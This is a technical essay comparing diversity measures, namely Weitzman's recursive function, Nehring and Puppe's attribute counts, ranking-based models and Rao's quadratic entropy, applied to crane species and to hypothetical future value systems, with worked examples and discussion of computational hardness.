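| Euclidean, between weights | 44.7 | 48.3 | 78.9 |
| Square root of Kendall | 2.45 | 3.41 | 4.86 |

Scores in different rows have different units, so they can only be compared within a row. Future A scores higher than Future B in one row, the same in two and lower in two. Its score ranges from 72% to 150% of Future B's. A report should give this range instead of an average, which would hide the disagreement between rows. This evidence doesn't support the claim that either future is more diverse.

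The last column is higher than Future B in every row, by between 42% and 125%, so a researcher could reasonably report that replacing V3 with V5 would make Future B more diverse. But that result is limited to five distances that all start from the same four goods, and none weights the six pairs of goods very unequally. V4 and V5 disagree only when liberty or welfare competes with tradition or knowledge. If each of those four pairs had less than an eighth of the weight of either other pair, V5 would be almost a copy of V4, and the replacement would lower the score.

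## Computing Weitzman's diversity function

Every score in the last table comes from one rule, which builds the diversity of a set out of the diversity of smaller sets. Weitzman defines it as

V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where d(i, S without i) is the distance from item i to its nearest neighbour among the other members. To apply the rule, take one item out, note how far it was from its nearest neighbour, and add the score of the items that remain. Do this for every item in turn and keep the largest result. The remaining items need a score too, so the same step applies to them, and so on until only one item is left. A set with one member gets a starting value, d0, which is the same for every item.

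The process is simpler to describe backwards. Someone starts with any item and adds the others one at a time. Each new item increases the total by its distance from the nearest item already in the set. Different orders can give different totals, and the Weitzman score is the largest of them.

In *Query Answering Under Volume-Based Diversity Functions*, Arenas, Merkl and colleagues (2025) point out flaws in two simpler formulas. The sum of all the distances in a set rewards near-copies, and the smallest distance can fall when the set gains a member. In Future A, the sum is 6, the distance between V1 and V5. If a second community adopts V1 and is listed separately, the sum doubles to 12. The smallest distance is also 6, but it drops to 1 when V2 is added. Weitzman's score stays at 6 when the copy is added and rises to 7 when V2 is added.

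### Four cranes

The genetic distances in Weitzman's crane paper are in hundredths of a degree Celsius and are roughly proportional to the mismatch between two species' DNA. Four species are enough to show how the recursion works.

| | Black crowned | Grey crowned | Eurasian | Whooping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black crowned | 0 | 86 | 336 | 399 |
| Grey crowned | 86 | 0 | 355 | 371 |
| Eurasian | 336 | 355 | 0 | 29 |
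| Whooping | 399 | 371 | 29 | 0 |

The two crowned cranes are close relatives, and so are the Eurasian and whooping cranes, but the two pairs are far apart. For three items, the recursion gives the largest of the three distances plus the smallest, so it is easy to work out the result of removing each species first.

| Taken out first | Distance to nearest neighbour | Score of the other three | Total |
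|---|---|---|---|
| Black crowned | 86 | 371 + 29 = 400 | 486 |
| Grey crowned | 86 | 399 + 29 = 428 | 514 |
| Eurasian | 29 | 399 + 86 = 485 | 514 |
| Whooping | 29 | 355 + 86 = 441 | 470 |

The score is 514. One way to reach it is to start with the black crowned crane, then add the whooping crane (399), the grey crowned crane (86) and the Eurasian crane (29).

There are 24 orders, and every total includes the 86 and the 29. The remaining distance is one of the four between the two pairs, so the total is 451, 470, 486 or 514. Four orders give 514 and eight give 451. One way to get 451 is to always add the closest remaining species, for example by starting with the Eurasian crane and adding the whooping (29), black crowned (336) and grey crowned (86) cranes. This nearest-neighbour total is the smallest, and it equals the length of the shortest network that links all the items.

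Weitzman sets the starting value at 680, the genetic distance from the cranes to the limpkin, their nearest relative outside the family. With it, the four cranes score 1,194. The starting value adds the same amount to every set with at least one member, so it never changes which of these sets scores higher or by how much. But it changes percentages and determines the value of the last surviving member. Without a starting value, a future with one value system and a future with none both score zero.

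### The five value systems

Under the Kendall distance, all five value systems together score 10. V1 and V5 are 6 apart, V4 then adds 2, and V2 and V3 add 1 each. As before, Future A scores 6 and Future B scores 4.

Future A's score is therefore 50% higher than Future B's. If the starting value were 10, the scores would be 16 and 14, and A's would be only 14% higher. Anyone who reports a percentage should also report the starting value.

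Removing one system at a time from the full set shows what each contributes to it.

| System lost | Score of the other four | Loss | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| V2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| V3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| V4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| V5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

By the recursion, the loss is never smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour. For V1, V4 and V5 it is larger.

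### When the order makes no difference

Nehring and Puppe report Weitzman's proof that all orders give the same total if and only if the distance is ultrametric, meaning that the two largest distances among any three items are equal. The "only if" half is easy to see with three items whose distances are a ≤ b ≤ c. Starting with the most distant pair gives c + a, and starting with either of the other pairs gives b + a, so the totals are equal only if b = c.

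For the other half, suppose the distance is ultrametric and two newcomers, x and y, join a set one after the other. If x is closer to the existing members than y is, the ultrametric condition implies that y is at least as far from x as from y's nearest existing member. Each newcomer therefore contributes its distance to its nearest existing member, whichever joins first. If x and y are equally far from the existing members, both orders give the same total by symmetry. Swapping two neighbours in the order therefore never changes the total, and a series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, so every order gives the same total.

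For the three churches in the earlier example, whose distances are 509, 972 and 972 years, every order gives 509 + 972 = 1,481.

The score of an ultrametric set is also the total length of the branches on its family tree, provided that the starting value is the distance back to the root. Here the root is the break of 1054, so the starting value is 972 years, the length of the Orthodox line. The Catholic line adds another 972 years. The Lutherans share the Catholic line until 1517, so they add only the 509 years since then, which is their distance to their nearest relative. The total is 2,453 years.

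The tree would lose 509 years if either the Lutherans or the Catholics disappeared. If both disappeared, it would lose 1,481 years, because the 463 years they share between 1054 and 1517 would no longer lead to any living church. The last survivor of a lineage therefore contributes more to diversity than it did while a close relative was alive.

When the distances are not ultrametric, the recursion still generates a tree, and Weitzman shows that the score can be read as that tree's total branch length. But the tree may fit the measured distances badly. For the four cranes, it joins the Eurasian and whooping cranes at 29, the crowned cranes at 86, and the two pairs at 399, although three of the four measured distances between the pairs are less than 399.

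Some uncertainty about the tree matters little for measuring diversity. Weitzman could not confidently place the wattled, Siberian and sandhill cranes among the other non-crowned cranes. He argues that this may trouble a taxonomist but not someone trying to preserve diversity, because all three are clearly far from their nearest relatives. Historians who disagree about which older tradition a religion grew out of could likewise agree on roughly how much diversity would be lost if it disappeared, if it is far from all the candidates.

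### Contributions that grow with the set

Adding the whooping crane to the Eurasian crane alone raises the score by 29, the distance between them. Adding it to all three other cranes, including the Eurasian, raises the score by 73, from 441 to 514, even though the Eurasian crane is still its nearest neighbour.

The extra 44 comes from the distance between the two pairs. Without the whooping crane, the largest such distance is 355, between the Eurasian and grey crowned cranes. Including the whooping crane raises it to 399. Under a steady molecular clock, all four distances between the pairs would be equal, so the 44 probably reflects measurement error or uneven rates of change more than anything distinctive about whooping cranes. Because of it, losing the whooping crane reduces diversity by 73 and losing the Eurasian crane by only 29, even though they are each other's closest relatives.

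Nehring and Puppe call this property counterintuitive. They think an object should never add more diversity to a set than to one of its subsets, a condition called submodularity. Arenas and colleagues give an example with four items in which Weitzman's score breaks this condition. The first two items score 2, and adding either of the others brings the score to 3, but adding both brings it to 5, so whichever is added second contributes 2 instead of 1.

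The same thing happens with the five rankings. V5 adds 4 to V4 alone but 6 to all of Future B. The larger figure is hard to justify. V4 already shares two of V5's six judgments, so only four are new to Future B.

This matters for anyone who chooses what to preserve one item at a time. With a submodular measure, always picking the item that adds most is fairly safe. Arenas and colleagues use a classical theorem to show that, for their own measures, this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of the same size. The theorem does not cover Weitzman's score. A foundation using that score might turn down two traditions that each add little alone but would add a lot together.

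Another weakness appears in sets of three, where the score is the largest distance plus the smallest, so the middle distance has no effect. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (Dowden, 2018) gives an example in which B and C are both 9 units from A, but B is further than C from another item, F. The set {A, B, F} seems slightly more diverse than {A, C, F}, yet both score 30.

Dowden also compares Weitzman's score with phylogenetic diversity, the length of the smallest part of a tree that connects a set of organisms. Weitzman's score does better here because it counts intermediate members. Suppose A and F are 21 units apart and D lies on the path between them, 13 from A and 8 from F. Adding D leaves phylogenetic diversity unchanged, because the path already passes through D, but raises Weitzman's score from 21 to 29. Among value systems, D would be a compromise, such as the ranking KLWT, which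 is 3 units from V1 and 3 from V5. Adding KLWT to Future A raises the Weitzman score from 6 to 9. Most people would probably agree that a society with two extremes and a middle position is more diverse than one with only the extremes.

### Always adding the closest item

Livermore describes the Weitzman index as a sum that starts with a random member and always adds the closest remaining one. This gives the smallest total that any order can reach, while Weitzman's recursion gives the largest. The two totals are equal when the distance between species is the time since their common ancestor. They differ for most other distances, including the one Livermore suggests for comparing lives.

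The nearest-neighbour total can fall when a set gains a member. The rankings WLTK, LTWK and LWKT are each 2 units from the other two, so their nearest-neighbour total is 4. LWTK is 1 unit from all three. Adding it lowers the total to 3, because three links of length 1 now connect the whole set, but raises Weitzman's score from 4 to 5. The nearest-neighbour total is therefore unsuitable for comparing how much diversity different futures preserve, since it would rise when the last person who held LWTK died.

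The choice between the totals can also decide which future ranks higher. With the Euclidean distance between weights, Future A scores 44.7 on both totals, while Future B scores 48.3 on Weitzman's and 42.4 on the nearest-neighbour total. Two researchers with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions while both believing they were using Weitzman's index. With the Kendall distance, Future A ranks higher either way, scoring 6 against Future B's 4 or 3.

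### The axioms of Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu

Economists often justify a measure by listing conditions that it alone satisfies. In *The Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001) try to do this for Weitzman's score with three axioms.

1. **Simple monotonicity.** Of two pairs, the one whose members are further apart is more diverse.
2. **Independence.** Suppose two sets each gain a member, and each newcomer is equally far from its nearest neighbour and is the most crowded member of its enlarged set. The sets then keep their order. (The most crowded member is the one with the closest nearest neighbour, with ties going to the one whose second neighbour is closest, and so on.)
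3. **Link indifference.** Suppose a third item is no further from either member of a pair than they are from each other. The three together are then as diverse as a single pair whose distance equals the first pair's distance plus the third item's distance to its nearest neighbour.

In their 2002 paper, Bossert and colleagues prove that, if the available items are varied enough, only one way of ranking sets satisfies all three conditions. It scores a set by removing the most crowded item, recording that item's distance to its nearest neighbour, repeating this until one item is left, and adding up the recorded distances. They also offer a proof that this total always equals Weitzman's score. They present the result as an advantage because Weitzman's definition is implicit and theirs gives explicit steps.

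The two totals are equal for the four cranes but not for the five value systems. V4 is the most crowded of the five, so it is removed first and contributes 1. V1 is removed next and also contributes 1. V2 and V3 are 2 apart, so removing V2 contributes 2. The remaining pair, V3 and V5, contributes 5. These contributions add up to 9, while Weitzman's score is 10.

The proof wrongly assumes that, of the two closest items, removing the more crowded one leaves a set at least as diverse as removing the other. V4 and V2 are a closest pair, and V4 is the more crowded, but removing V4 leaves four systems with a diversity of 8, while removing V2 leaves four with a diversity of 9.

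The axioms therefore describe a different measure from Weitzman's, which satisfies simple monotonicity and link indifference but violates independence. For example, the sets {V1, V2, V3, V5} and {V1, V4, V5} both score 8. Suppose V4 is added to the first and V2 to the second. Each added system is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour and is the most crowded member of its set, so independence requires the two sets to remain tied, but their Weitzman scores become 10 and 9.

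Nehring and Puppe's survey repeats the claim that these axioms characterize Weitzman's ranking. Someone who finds independence compelling has a reason to prefer the other measure, but that measure also has a defect, because adding V2 to the other four systems leaves the total at 9 even though V2 differs from all of them.

### How long the calculation takes

Fifteen crane species can be put in about 1.3 trillion orders. Many of these orders pass through the same smaller sets of species, so a computer can score each set once instead of trying every order. Fifteen species have only 32,768 subsets. The 24 possible rankings of four goods have about 17 million subsets, which is still manageable, but sixty traditions have more than a billion billion.

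Weitzman also proved that it is enough to find the two closest items and try removing each of those, instead of every item in the set. For the four cranes, this means trying the removal of the Eurasian crane and of the whooping crane, then keeping the larger result. At worst, the number of cases still roughly doubles with each step.

Weitzman left open whether his diversity function can be computed quickly for arbitrary distances. Arenas, Merkl and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* that this computation is NP-hard. A fast method for arbitrary distances would therefore also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

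The proof uses a network of acquaintances. Two people are 1 unit apart if they know each other and 2 units apart if they don't, and everyone enters a room one at a time. Each person after the first contributes 2 if everyone inside is a stranger, and 1 otherwise. The highest total comes from first admitting the largest possible group of mutual strangers. If there are n people and that group has k members, the Weitzman score is n + k − 2. A quick way to compute the score would therefore be a quick way to find k, and finding k is a well-known hard problem. Future B has this structure. V1 and V4 are strangers, n is 4 and k is 2, so the score is 4.

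Computing Weitzman's diversity function remains hard even when each item is a record with just five entries and the distance is the number of entries that differ. The computation can therefore be hard even for a short questionnaire if each question allows many answers.

With ultrametric distances, by contrast, a computer can build the whole tree in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of items. It can also quickly find the most diverse subset of a given size, which is what a foundation needs to do when it can afford to preserve only ten of sixty traditions. For general distances, finding this subset is NP-hard even with much simpler measures, such as the sum of the distances. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) shows that the same is true of a prominent rival of Weitzman's measure, so switching formulas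 is unlikely to avoid the difficulty.

Fast methods for ultrametrics depend on a property that Weitzman's score does not have for all distances. Suppose we replace some of the value systems in a future with the same number of new ones. If the new systems are at least as diverse among themselves as the old ones were, and each is at least as far from the remaining systems as the one it replaces, the future should not become less diverse. *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* (2024) proves that the score never falls in this case when distances are ultrametric, but can fall when they are not.

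Useful estimates are still possible for large sets. The total from any order is a lower limit on the score, and always adding the most distant remaining item often gives a good one. For an upper limit, every item starts as its own group, and each step merges the two groups with the smallest distance between their most distant members. The sum of the distances at which the groups merge is the upper limit. This amounts to replacing the original distances with ultrametric ones that are never smaller, and larger distances cannot lower the score.

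For all fifteen cranes, the lower limit is 1,620 and the upper limit is 1,683, excluding the starting value. A calculation short enough to do by hand therefore gives the true score to within 4%. The nearest-neighbour total of 1,257 is far too low.

Livestock researchers already combine full calculations with estimates. *Analysis of conservation priorities of Iberoamerican cattle based on autosomal microsatellite markers* used one program to calculate how much branch length would be lost with each breed. For thirteen regional groups of breeds, it also ran an approximate method with a range of settings to check that the results were consistent.

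### Do cultures form a tree?

An ultrametric requires traditions to split without later borrowing from one another and to all change at the same pace. A simple check is to compare the Weitzman score with the nearest-neighbour total. The two are equal only if every order gives the same total, so if the Weitzman score is higher, the distances do not fit a tree of this kind. The country distances below are the published survey distances discussed earlier.

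| Set | Nearest-neighbour total | Weitzman score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China and Japan | 0.233 | 0.265 | 14% |
| Four cranes | 451 | 514 | 14% |
| Fifteen cranes | 1,257 | 1,620 to 1,683 | 29% to 34% |
| Five value systems | 7 | 10 | 43% |
| United States, Sweden and Colombia | 0.217 | 0.363 | 67% |

Larger sets have more room for an excess, so the fairest comparison is between the two sets of three countries. Their results are very different, partly because of the scale of the fixation index. Taking square roots, as suggested earlier, reduces the excess to 6% for the first set and 26% for the one with Sweden and Colombia. How tree-like the cultures appear can therefore vary a lot with the countries chosen, though two sets of three are too few to establish how tree-like the world's cultures are.

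A second check allows traditions to change at different speeds. Four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the pairs. On any tree, the two largest sums are equal, whether or not the rate of change is steady. For the four cranes, the sums are 115, 707 and 754. The two largest differ by about 6%, so a tree with uneven rates of change fits these birds quite well.

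For the four systems in Future B, the sums are 2, 2 and 4, so no tree fits them. These systems contain every combination of two independent choices, liberty or welfare first and tradition or knowledge last. In Nehring and Puppe's terms, the groups that share a feature overlap without one containing the other, which cannot happen on a family tree. The same pattern will appear wherever people decide each question separately. Since most disagreement about values lies within countries, among people who can talk to one another, the value systems found in surveys of individuals probably look more like Future B than like the cranes.

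Oddly, one value system's borrowing from another can raise the diversity score. Suppose two sister churches disagree with each other on 10 questions, and each disagrees with a distant philosophical school on 30. Every question has two possible answers. The distances are ultrametric, and the score is 30 + 10 = 40. One church then adopts the school's answer to 8 questions on which the churches had agreed. It is now 18 from its sister and 22 from the school, and the score rises to 48. If it adopts 10 such answers instead, it is halfway between the two and the score reaches its maximum of 50. Further borrowing lowers the score, because the church becomes a near-copy of the school.

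No stage adds a new answer to any question or changes the number of disputed questions. The nearest-neighbour total also stays at 40 until the church has borrowed more than 20 answers. Whether the rise to 50 is a mistake depends on what someone wants to preserve. If they care about distinct outlooks, they can reasonably count a thorough blend of two traditions as a new one, as many people would count medieval Catholic ethics after Aquinas. But they should not accept the extra 10 points if they care only that every answer still has a defender.

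Even settlements around distant stars, which could not borrow values from one another, would change at different speeds. If each ship carried founders from several older traditions, the first branches of the tree would already be blends of those traditions.

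## Counting attributes when pairwise distances are not enough

If the goal is only for each answer to be given by at least one value system, we can count the answers directly instead of converting them into distances. Nehring and Puppe (2002) proposed a general method of this kind in *A Theory of Diversity*. They list the features that items might have, give each feature a weight, and add up the weights of the features found in the set, counting each feature once however many items share it. If the features are answers to a questionnaire, the score stays the same when a church replaces some of its answers with those of a distant philosophical school, provided its sister church still gives the old ones.

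Nehring and Puppe identify each attribute with the group of items that have it. Among whales, rhinos and sharks, for example, the attribute "mammal" is the group of whales and rhinos. Features with exactly the same holders merge into one attribute and their weights add up. The score is

v(S) = Σ λ(A), summed over every attribute A that at least one member of S has,

where λ(A) is the weight of A and is never negative. Suppose "mammal" has a weight of 3, and whales and rhinos each have features of their own worth 2. Each species scores 5 alone, but together they score 7 instead of 10.

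### What a newcomer adds

Adding an item to a set raises the score by the total weight of the item's attributes that no existing member has. Any other items that join first can only add to the attributes already present, so this item's contribution stays the same or falls as the set grows.

Weitzman's score has no such guarantee, which is why V5 could add more to all of Future B than to V4 alone. If each attribute has the form "ranks x above y" and a weight of 1, V5 adds 4 in both cases.

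Adding V2 to a set that contains only V1 reduces what V3 would contribute to the diversity score by the total weight of the attributes that V2 and V3 share and V1 lacks. Weights can therefore be inferred from scores, and Nehring and Puppe show that the scores of all possible sets determine every weight uniquely.

Written as an attribute count, Weitzman's score can require negative weights. With Kendall distances, V3 adds 1 to V1 alone but 2 to V1 and V2 together, so the attributes that V2 and V3 share but V1 lacks would need a total weight of −1. For any three items with distances a ≤ b ≤ c, the attributes shared only by the two furthest apart would have a total weight of b − c. This is negative unless the two largest distances are equal, as they are in an ultrametric. Arenas and colleagues prove that with ultrametric distances, Weitzman's score is an attribute count for sets of any size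 if the starting value is the largest distance between any two items.

### When distances are enough

A list of weighted attributes also produces distances. The distance from x to y is the weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks, which is what x would add if y were the only other item. This distance can depend on the direction. For example, a creed with fifty commitments adds 47 to a sect that keeps only three of them, while the sect adds nothing to the creed. The two directions agree for every pair only if all items have the same total weight. Rankings of four goods meet this condition under the "x above y" list, since each ranking orders six pairs.

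Nehring and Puppe ask when these distances and the scores of single items determine the diversity of a whole set. The simplest case where they do is a hierarchy, in which any two attributes that share an item are nested, as "Lutheran" is within "Christian". Adding an item then increases diversity by its distance to the closest item already in the set, so Weitzman's recursion and attribute counting agree. For the three churches discussed earlier, each attribute corresponds to a branch of the family tree, and its weight is the branch's length.

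In *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, Nehring and Puppe (2003) expect that distances in real applications will rarely fit a hierarchy. Adding the attribute "lives in the ocean" to the animal example breaks the hierarchy, because whales share that attribute with sharks and "mammal" with rhinos. The animals still fit on a line, in the order rhino, whale, shark. On a line, any attribute that two items share must also belong to every item between them, and the diversity score is the value of the item at one end plus the distances between neighbours.

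An example with three political parties on a line shows how this differs from Weitzman's score. One party accepts tax rates from 20% to 40%, the next from 30% to 50%, and the last from 40% to 60%. If each percentage point of acceptable rates has a weight of 1, each party alone scores 20. Neighbours are 10 apart and the outer parties are 20 apart. The line formula gives 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, which is the full range from 20% to 60%. Weitzman's score, with a starting value of 20, is 50 because it adds 10 for the middle party, even though the other two together accept every rate it accepts.

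People who think a middle position adds diversity can still count attributes, but they have to include what that position adds as an attribute, such as the belief that neither extreme should get its way.

A family of attributes has a cycle if three or more items can be arranged in a circle so that each pair of neighbours shares an attribute that no other item in the circle has. Hierarchies and lines have no cycles. Nehring and Puppe prove that pairwise distances and the scores of single items determine diversity, with larger distances never lowering it, if and only if there is no cycle. The "only if" half needs a mild technical condition. If there is no cycle and all single items have the same score, diversity is that score plus the length of the shortest network linking the items.

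That length is the nearest-neighbour total, which looked unsuitable earlier because it could fall when a set gained a member. An attribute score never falls when a set grows, so the total cannot fall either if the distances come from an acyclic family. The distances between the rankings for which it fell therefore cannot come from such a family.

Two groups of creeds can have the same pairwise distances but different total numbers of attributes. Suppose that in the first group, P and Q are theists, Q and R are pacifists, and R and P are socialists. In the second group, all three creeds are theist, and only P is also pacifist, only Q is also socialist and only R is also vegetarian. In both groups, every creed has two attributes, exactly one of which any given other creed lacks, so the single scores and the distances are identical. But the first group has three attributes in all, while the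 second has four. In the first group, R adds nothing to the total because P and Q already have both of its attributes between them, even though R differs from each.

### Four moral codes

Cycles are likely whenever people answer several questions independently. Nehring and Puppe give an example with points on a hypercube, a cube with more than three dimensions. Each point can stand for a moral code that answers four yes/no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The questions might be whether people may lie to protect a friend, whether they may eat meat, whether the rich must support the poor, and whether the state may punish blasphemy.

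| Mixed group | Vegetarian group |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 0011 | 0011 |
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0110 | 1001 |

In both groups, any two codes disagree on exactly two questions. A formula that uses only these distances must give both groups the same score, and Weitzman's gives both 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. But every code in the vegetarian group forbids eating meat. If we count the answers that at least one code gives, the mixed group has all 8 and the vegetarian group has 7. We can't determine from the distances alone whether disagreement on a moral question has disappeared.

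Nehring and Puppe call the mixed group unambiguously more diverse. This is true if all attributes that fix the same number of answers have equal weight, as they assume, but not in general. Each group has 18 of the 24 possible pairs of answers, such as "may lie, and must not eat meat". The vegetarian group has all four combinations of answers to any two of the questions about lying, the poor and blasphemy. The mixed group has only three of the four for every pair of questions. Someone who cares mainly about how people combine their views on those three subjects could reasonably prefer the vegetarian group.

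Arenas and colleagues prove a related result for database records. No formula that combines pairwise distances can always reproduce a count of the different entries if it never falls when those distances grow and depends only on which entries match, not on what the entries are.

### Eight lists for rankings

Ammann and Puppe apply the method to groups of people who rank the same alternatives. Each of their eight models uses a different kind of attribute. They don't specify the weights, but giving every attribute a weight of 1 produces scores for the two futures.

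| Model | Each attribute is | Possible | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | putting x first | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Condorcet | ranking x above y | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Rising rank | having x among the top k | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Rank | having x in exactly position k | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Top alternatives | having a particular set as the top k | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Increasing rank difference | ranking x at least k places above y | 36 | 20 | 16 |
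| Rank difference | ranking x exactly k places above y | 36 | 12 | 16 |
| Cardinality | being one particular ranking | 24 | 2 | 4 |

Future A scores higher in four rows and Future B in two. If we treat the four goods alike, so that "liberty first" has the same weight as "knowledge first", changing the weights can reverse only the row for increasing rank difference, by giving enough weight to gaps of three places. For these two futures, the choice of model matters more than the weights within it.

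Each model has a rule for when a newcomer adds diversity. In the plurality model, a ranking adds diversity exactly when nobody else puts the same good first. A longer list of attributes can give the same rule. If we add the attribute "puts tradition or knowledge first", the first person to have it is also the first to have either "puts tradition first" or "puts knowledge first", so the same newcomers add diversity as before. Ammann and Puppe prove that a list is the shortest one for its rule exactly when no attribute on it is a union of others. The extra attribute can still change the scores. Giving it some weight would break the tie in the plurality row, because Future A has it and Future B does not.

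They also show that one model registers every newcomer that another does if each attribute of the less sensitive model is a union of attributes from the more sensitive one. For example, being among the top two means being exactly first or exactly second, so the rank model registers every newcomer that the rising rank model does.

Greater sensitivity favours the future with more members in this example. When "among the top k" changes to "in exactly position k", Future A's lead of 10 to 8 becomes a tie. When "at least k places above" changes to "exactly k places above", a lead of 20 to 16 becomes a deficit of 12 to 16. In the cardinality model, no two rankings share an attribute and the score is just the number of rankings, which is the measure that needed replacing.

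A foundation that can preserve only a few value systems would want to know which set has the most attributes. If each ranking has m of the M possible attributes, then n rankings together can have at most n × m or M, whichever is smaller. Ammann and Puppe report that some set always reaches this limit in the plurality, Condorcet, rising rank, rank and cardinality models. The rankings LWTK, WTKL, TKLW and KLWT put each good in each position once, and together they have every attribute in the first four of those models. Future B also has four members, but together they have only half to two-thirds of the attributes in each of those four models.

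Choosing systems one at a time can still miss a most diverse set. With five alternatives, Ammann and Puppe find a pair that is most diverse under increasing rank difference but belongs to no most diverse set of three. A foundation that saved that pair and later found money for a third system could not reach a most diverse set of three by adding to it.

Some natural measures don't fit the method at all, such as the number of Pareto optimal alternatives. An alternative is Pareto optimal if there is no other that everyone prefers to it. If everyone ranks three options abc, only a qualifies, and adding someone who ranks them acb changes nothing. If the group also includes someone who ranks them bca, both a and b qualify, and adding the same newcomer raises the number to three. The newcomer adds more to the larger group, so no list of attributes with non-negative weights could produce these numbers.

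### A ranking and its reverse

Future A already has all 12 attributes in the Condorcet model, because V1 and V5 put every pair of goods in opposite orders. Adding V2, V3 and V4, or even all 22 other rankings, leaves the score at 12. The same is true for any number of goods. With ten goods, any ranking and its reverse together have all 90 attributes, so the other 3,628,798 rankings add nothing.

Ammann and Puppe conclude that the Condorcet model is too coarse to use alone. Other researchers have found the same fault in other measures. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) reports the criticism that many older measures of preference diversity do not separate it from polarization. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026), an index built only from pairwise comparisons did poorly at distinguishing a population split into opposing camps from one with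 rankings of every kind.

One remedy is to look at more than two goods at a time. *Local Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2024) counts how many different orders a set of rankings gives each group of three or more alternatives. Four goods form four groups of three, each with six possible orders, so the maximum is 24. Future A has 8 of these orders, and only a much more varied future could have all 24. But Future B also has 8, so the remedy removes both the oddity and Future A's lead over Future B.

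Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, object that all such methods require a choice of what to count. They propose outer diversity, which is based on the average distance from a randomly chosen ranking to the nearest one in the set. The score runs from 0 for a single ranking to 1 for all possible rankings. In Future A, the average distance is 1.83 swaps and the score is 0.39. In Future B, the distance is 2 swaps and the score is 0.33.

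Outer diversity has the appeal of being a single number with a clear meaning, but it is also an attribute count, so it still depends on which attributes are chosen. Suppose each attribute is "being within k swaps of ranking r", for each of the 24 rankings and each k from 0 to 5. Future A then has 100 of the 144 attributes and Future B has 96. A single ranking has 72, and rescaling so that 72 becomes 0 and 144 becomes 1 gives exactly the outer diversity scores. This choice of attributes gives equal weight to closeness to every possible ranking, including rankings that nobody has ever held.

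Outer diversity does at least measure something different from the number of rankings in a set. In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) computed it for 256,895 sets of rankings of six candidates, all sets for which majority voting never produces a cycle. Its correlation with the number of rankings was only 0.345.

### The price of choosing weights

With n items there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of items that might share a feature. Each attribute needs a weight, which is a judgment about how much the shared feature matters. Five value systems have ten pairwise distances but 31 possible attributes, and the 24 rankings of four goods have 16,777,215 possible attributes.

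Giving every possible attribute the same weight does not help, because the score would then depend only on the number of systems, as it did with the completely neutral distance.

Nehring and Puppe reduce the work by excluding whole classes of attributes. They argue that if two features matter, having both can matter too, but that "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" is an artificial feature. Four yes/no questions allow 16 different codes and therefore 65,535 attributes. If only combinations of answers can count, 81 remain. If the weight of each combination is also the product of separate weights for its parts, a researcher needs only 12 numbers, three for each question. But then someone who thought that religious socialism was a distinct outlook, and deserved more weight than the product of its parts, could not express that view without changing the weights of other combinations.

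Arenas and colleagues offer a more practical method, which gives each item its own list of features and measures the combined list, counting shared features once. They prove that this produces exactly the same measures as Nehring and Puppe's method for any finite collection. A researcher with sixty traditions and fifty commitments from each would need at most 3,000 weights, instead of more than a billion billion, and fewer if the traditions overlap. The researcher would still have to decide how finely to divide the commitments, as with the list of goods in a ranking.

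The weights could also come from the people concerned. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025), which applies the method to technologies and goods, weights each attribute by the total value that consumers assign to it. This approach seems risky for value systems, because a fair comparison of two futures needs the same weights for both. If the people in each future set their own weights, a future in which nobody cared about religion would give religious variety a weight of zero, and its score would not fall when the last religion disappeared.

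Nehring and Puppe also mention interpreting a weight as option value, the value of keeping something available in case people need it later. The weight of pacifism might then be the chance that a later society will need a tradition of refusing to fight, multiplied by how much that tradition would help. This makes part of the judgment a forecast, which evidence could in principle improve, although there may be very little evidence about a society several centuries away.

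## Formulas that use population shares or a scale of similarity

Weitzman's score and attribute counts don't depend on how many people hold each value system. If V5 shrinks from half of Future A's population to a single village, the Weitzman score is still 6. Measuring how often people would meet someone who disagrees with them requires a formula that uses population shares.

### The distance between two random people

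Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, is the expected distance between two people picked at random. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the formula as

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ d(i, j), summed over every i and j,

where pᵢ is the population share of value system i.

If half of Future A holds V1 and half holds V5, two people chosen at random hold different systems half the time. Those systems are 6 apart, so Q is 3. If Future B is split equally among its four systems, two people chosen at random are 0 apart a quarter of the time, 1 apart half the time and 2 apart a quarter of the time, so Q is 1.

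At 99:1, however, two random people in Future A differ only about 2% of the time, and Q drops to 0.12. If the minority's share is p, Future A scores 12p(1 − p), which is higher than the score of an evenly divided Future B only if p exceeds about 9.2%.

Rao's entropy is less sensitive than Weitzman's score to taking square roots of the distances, because small distances don't add up in an average as they do in a sum. This change put Future B ahead on Weitzman's score earlier. On Rao's entropy, an evenly split Future A still scores higher, 1.22 to 0.85, although its minority share now has to reach about 22% for it to overtake Future B.

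Rao's entropy also doesn't require a list of value systems. With Kendall distances, it is the average number of pairs of goods, out of six, that two randomly chosen people rank in opposite orders. The 53% rate of disagreement that Desmet and colleagues found within countries is a Rao score, with distance measured as the share of questions answered differently.

The drawback is that adding a value system can lower the score. If all five systems have equal shares, Q is 2.24, which is less than Future A's 3. No population that ranks four goods can score more than 3, because the score is highest when the population splits evenly on all six pairs of goods. Two opposed camps of equal size reach that maximum, and so does a population spread evenly over all 24 rankings.

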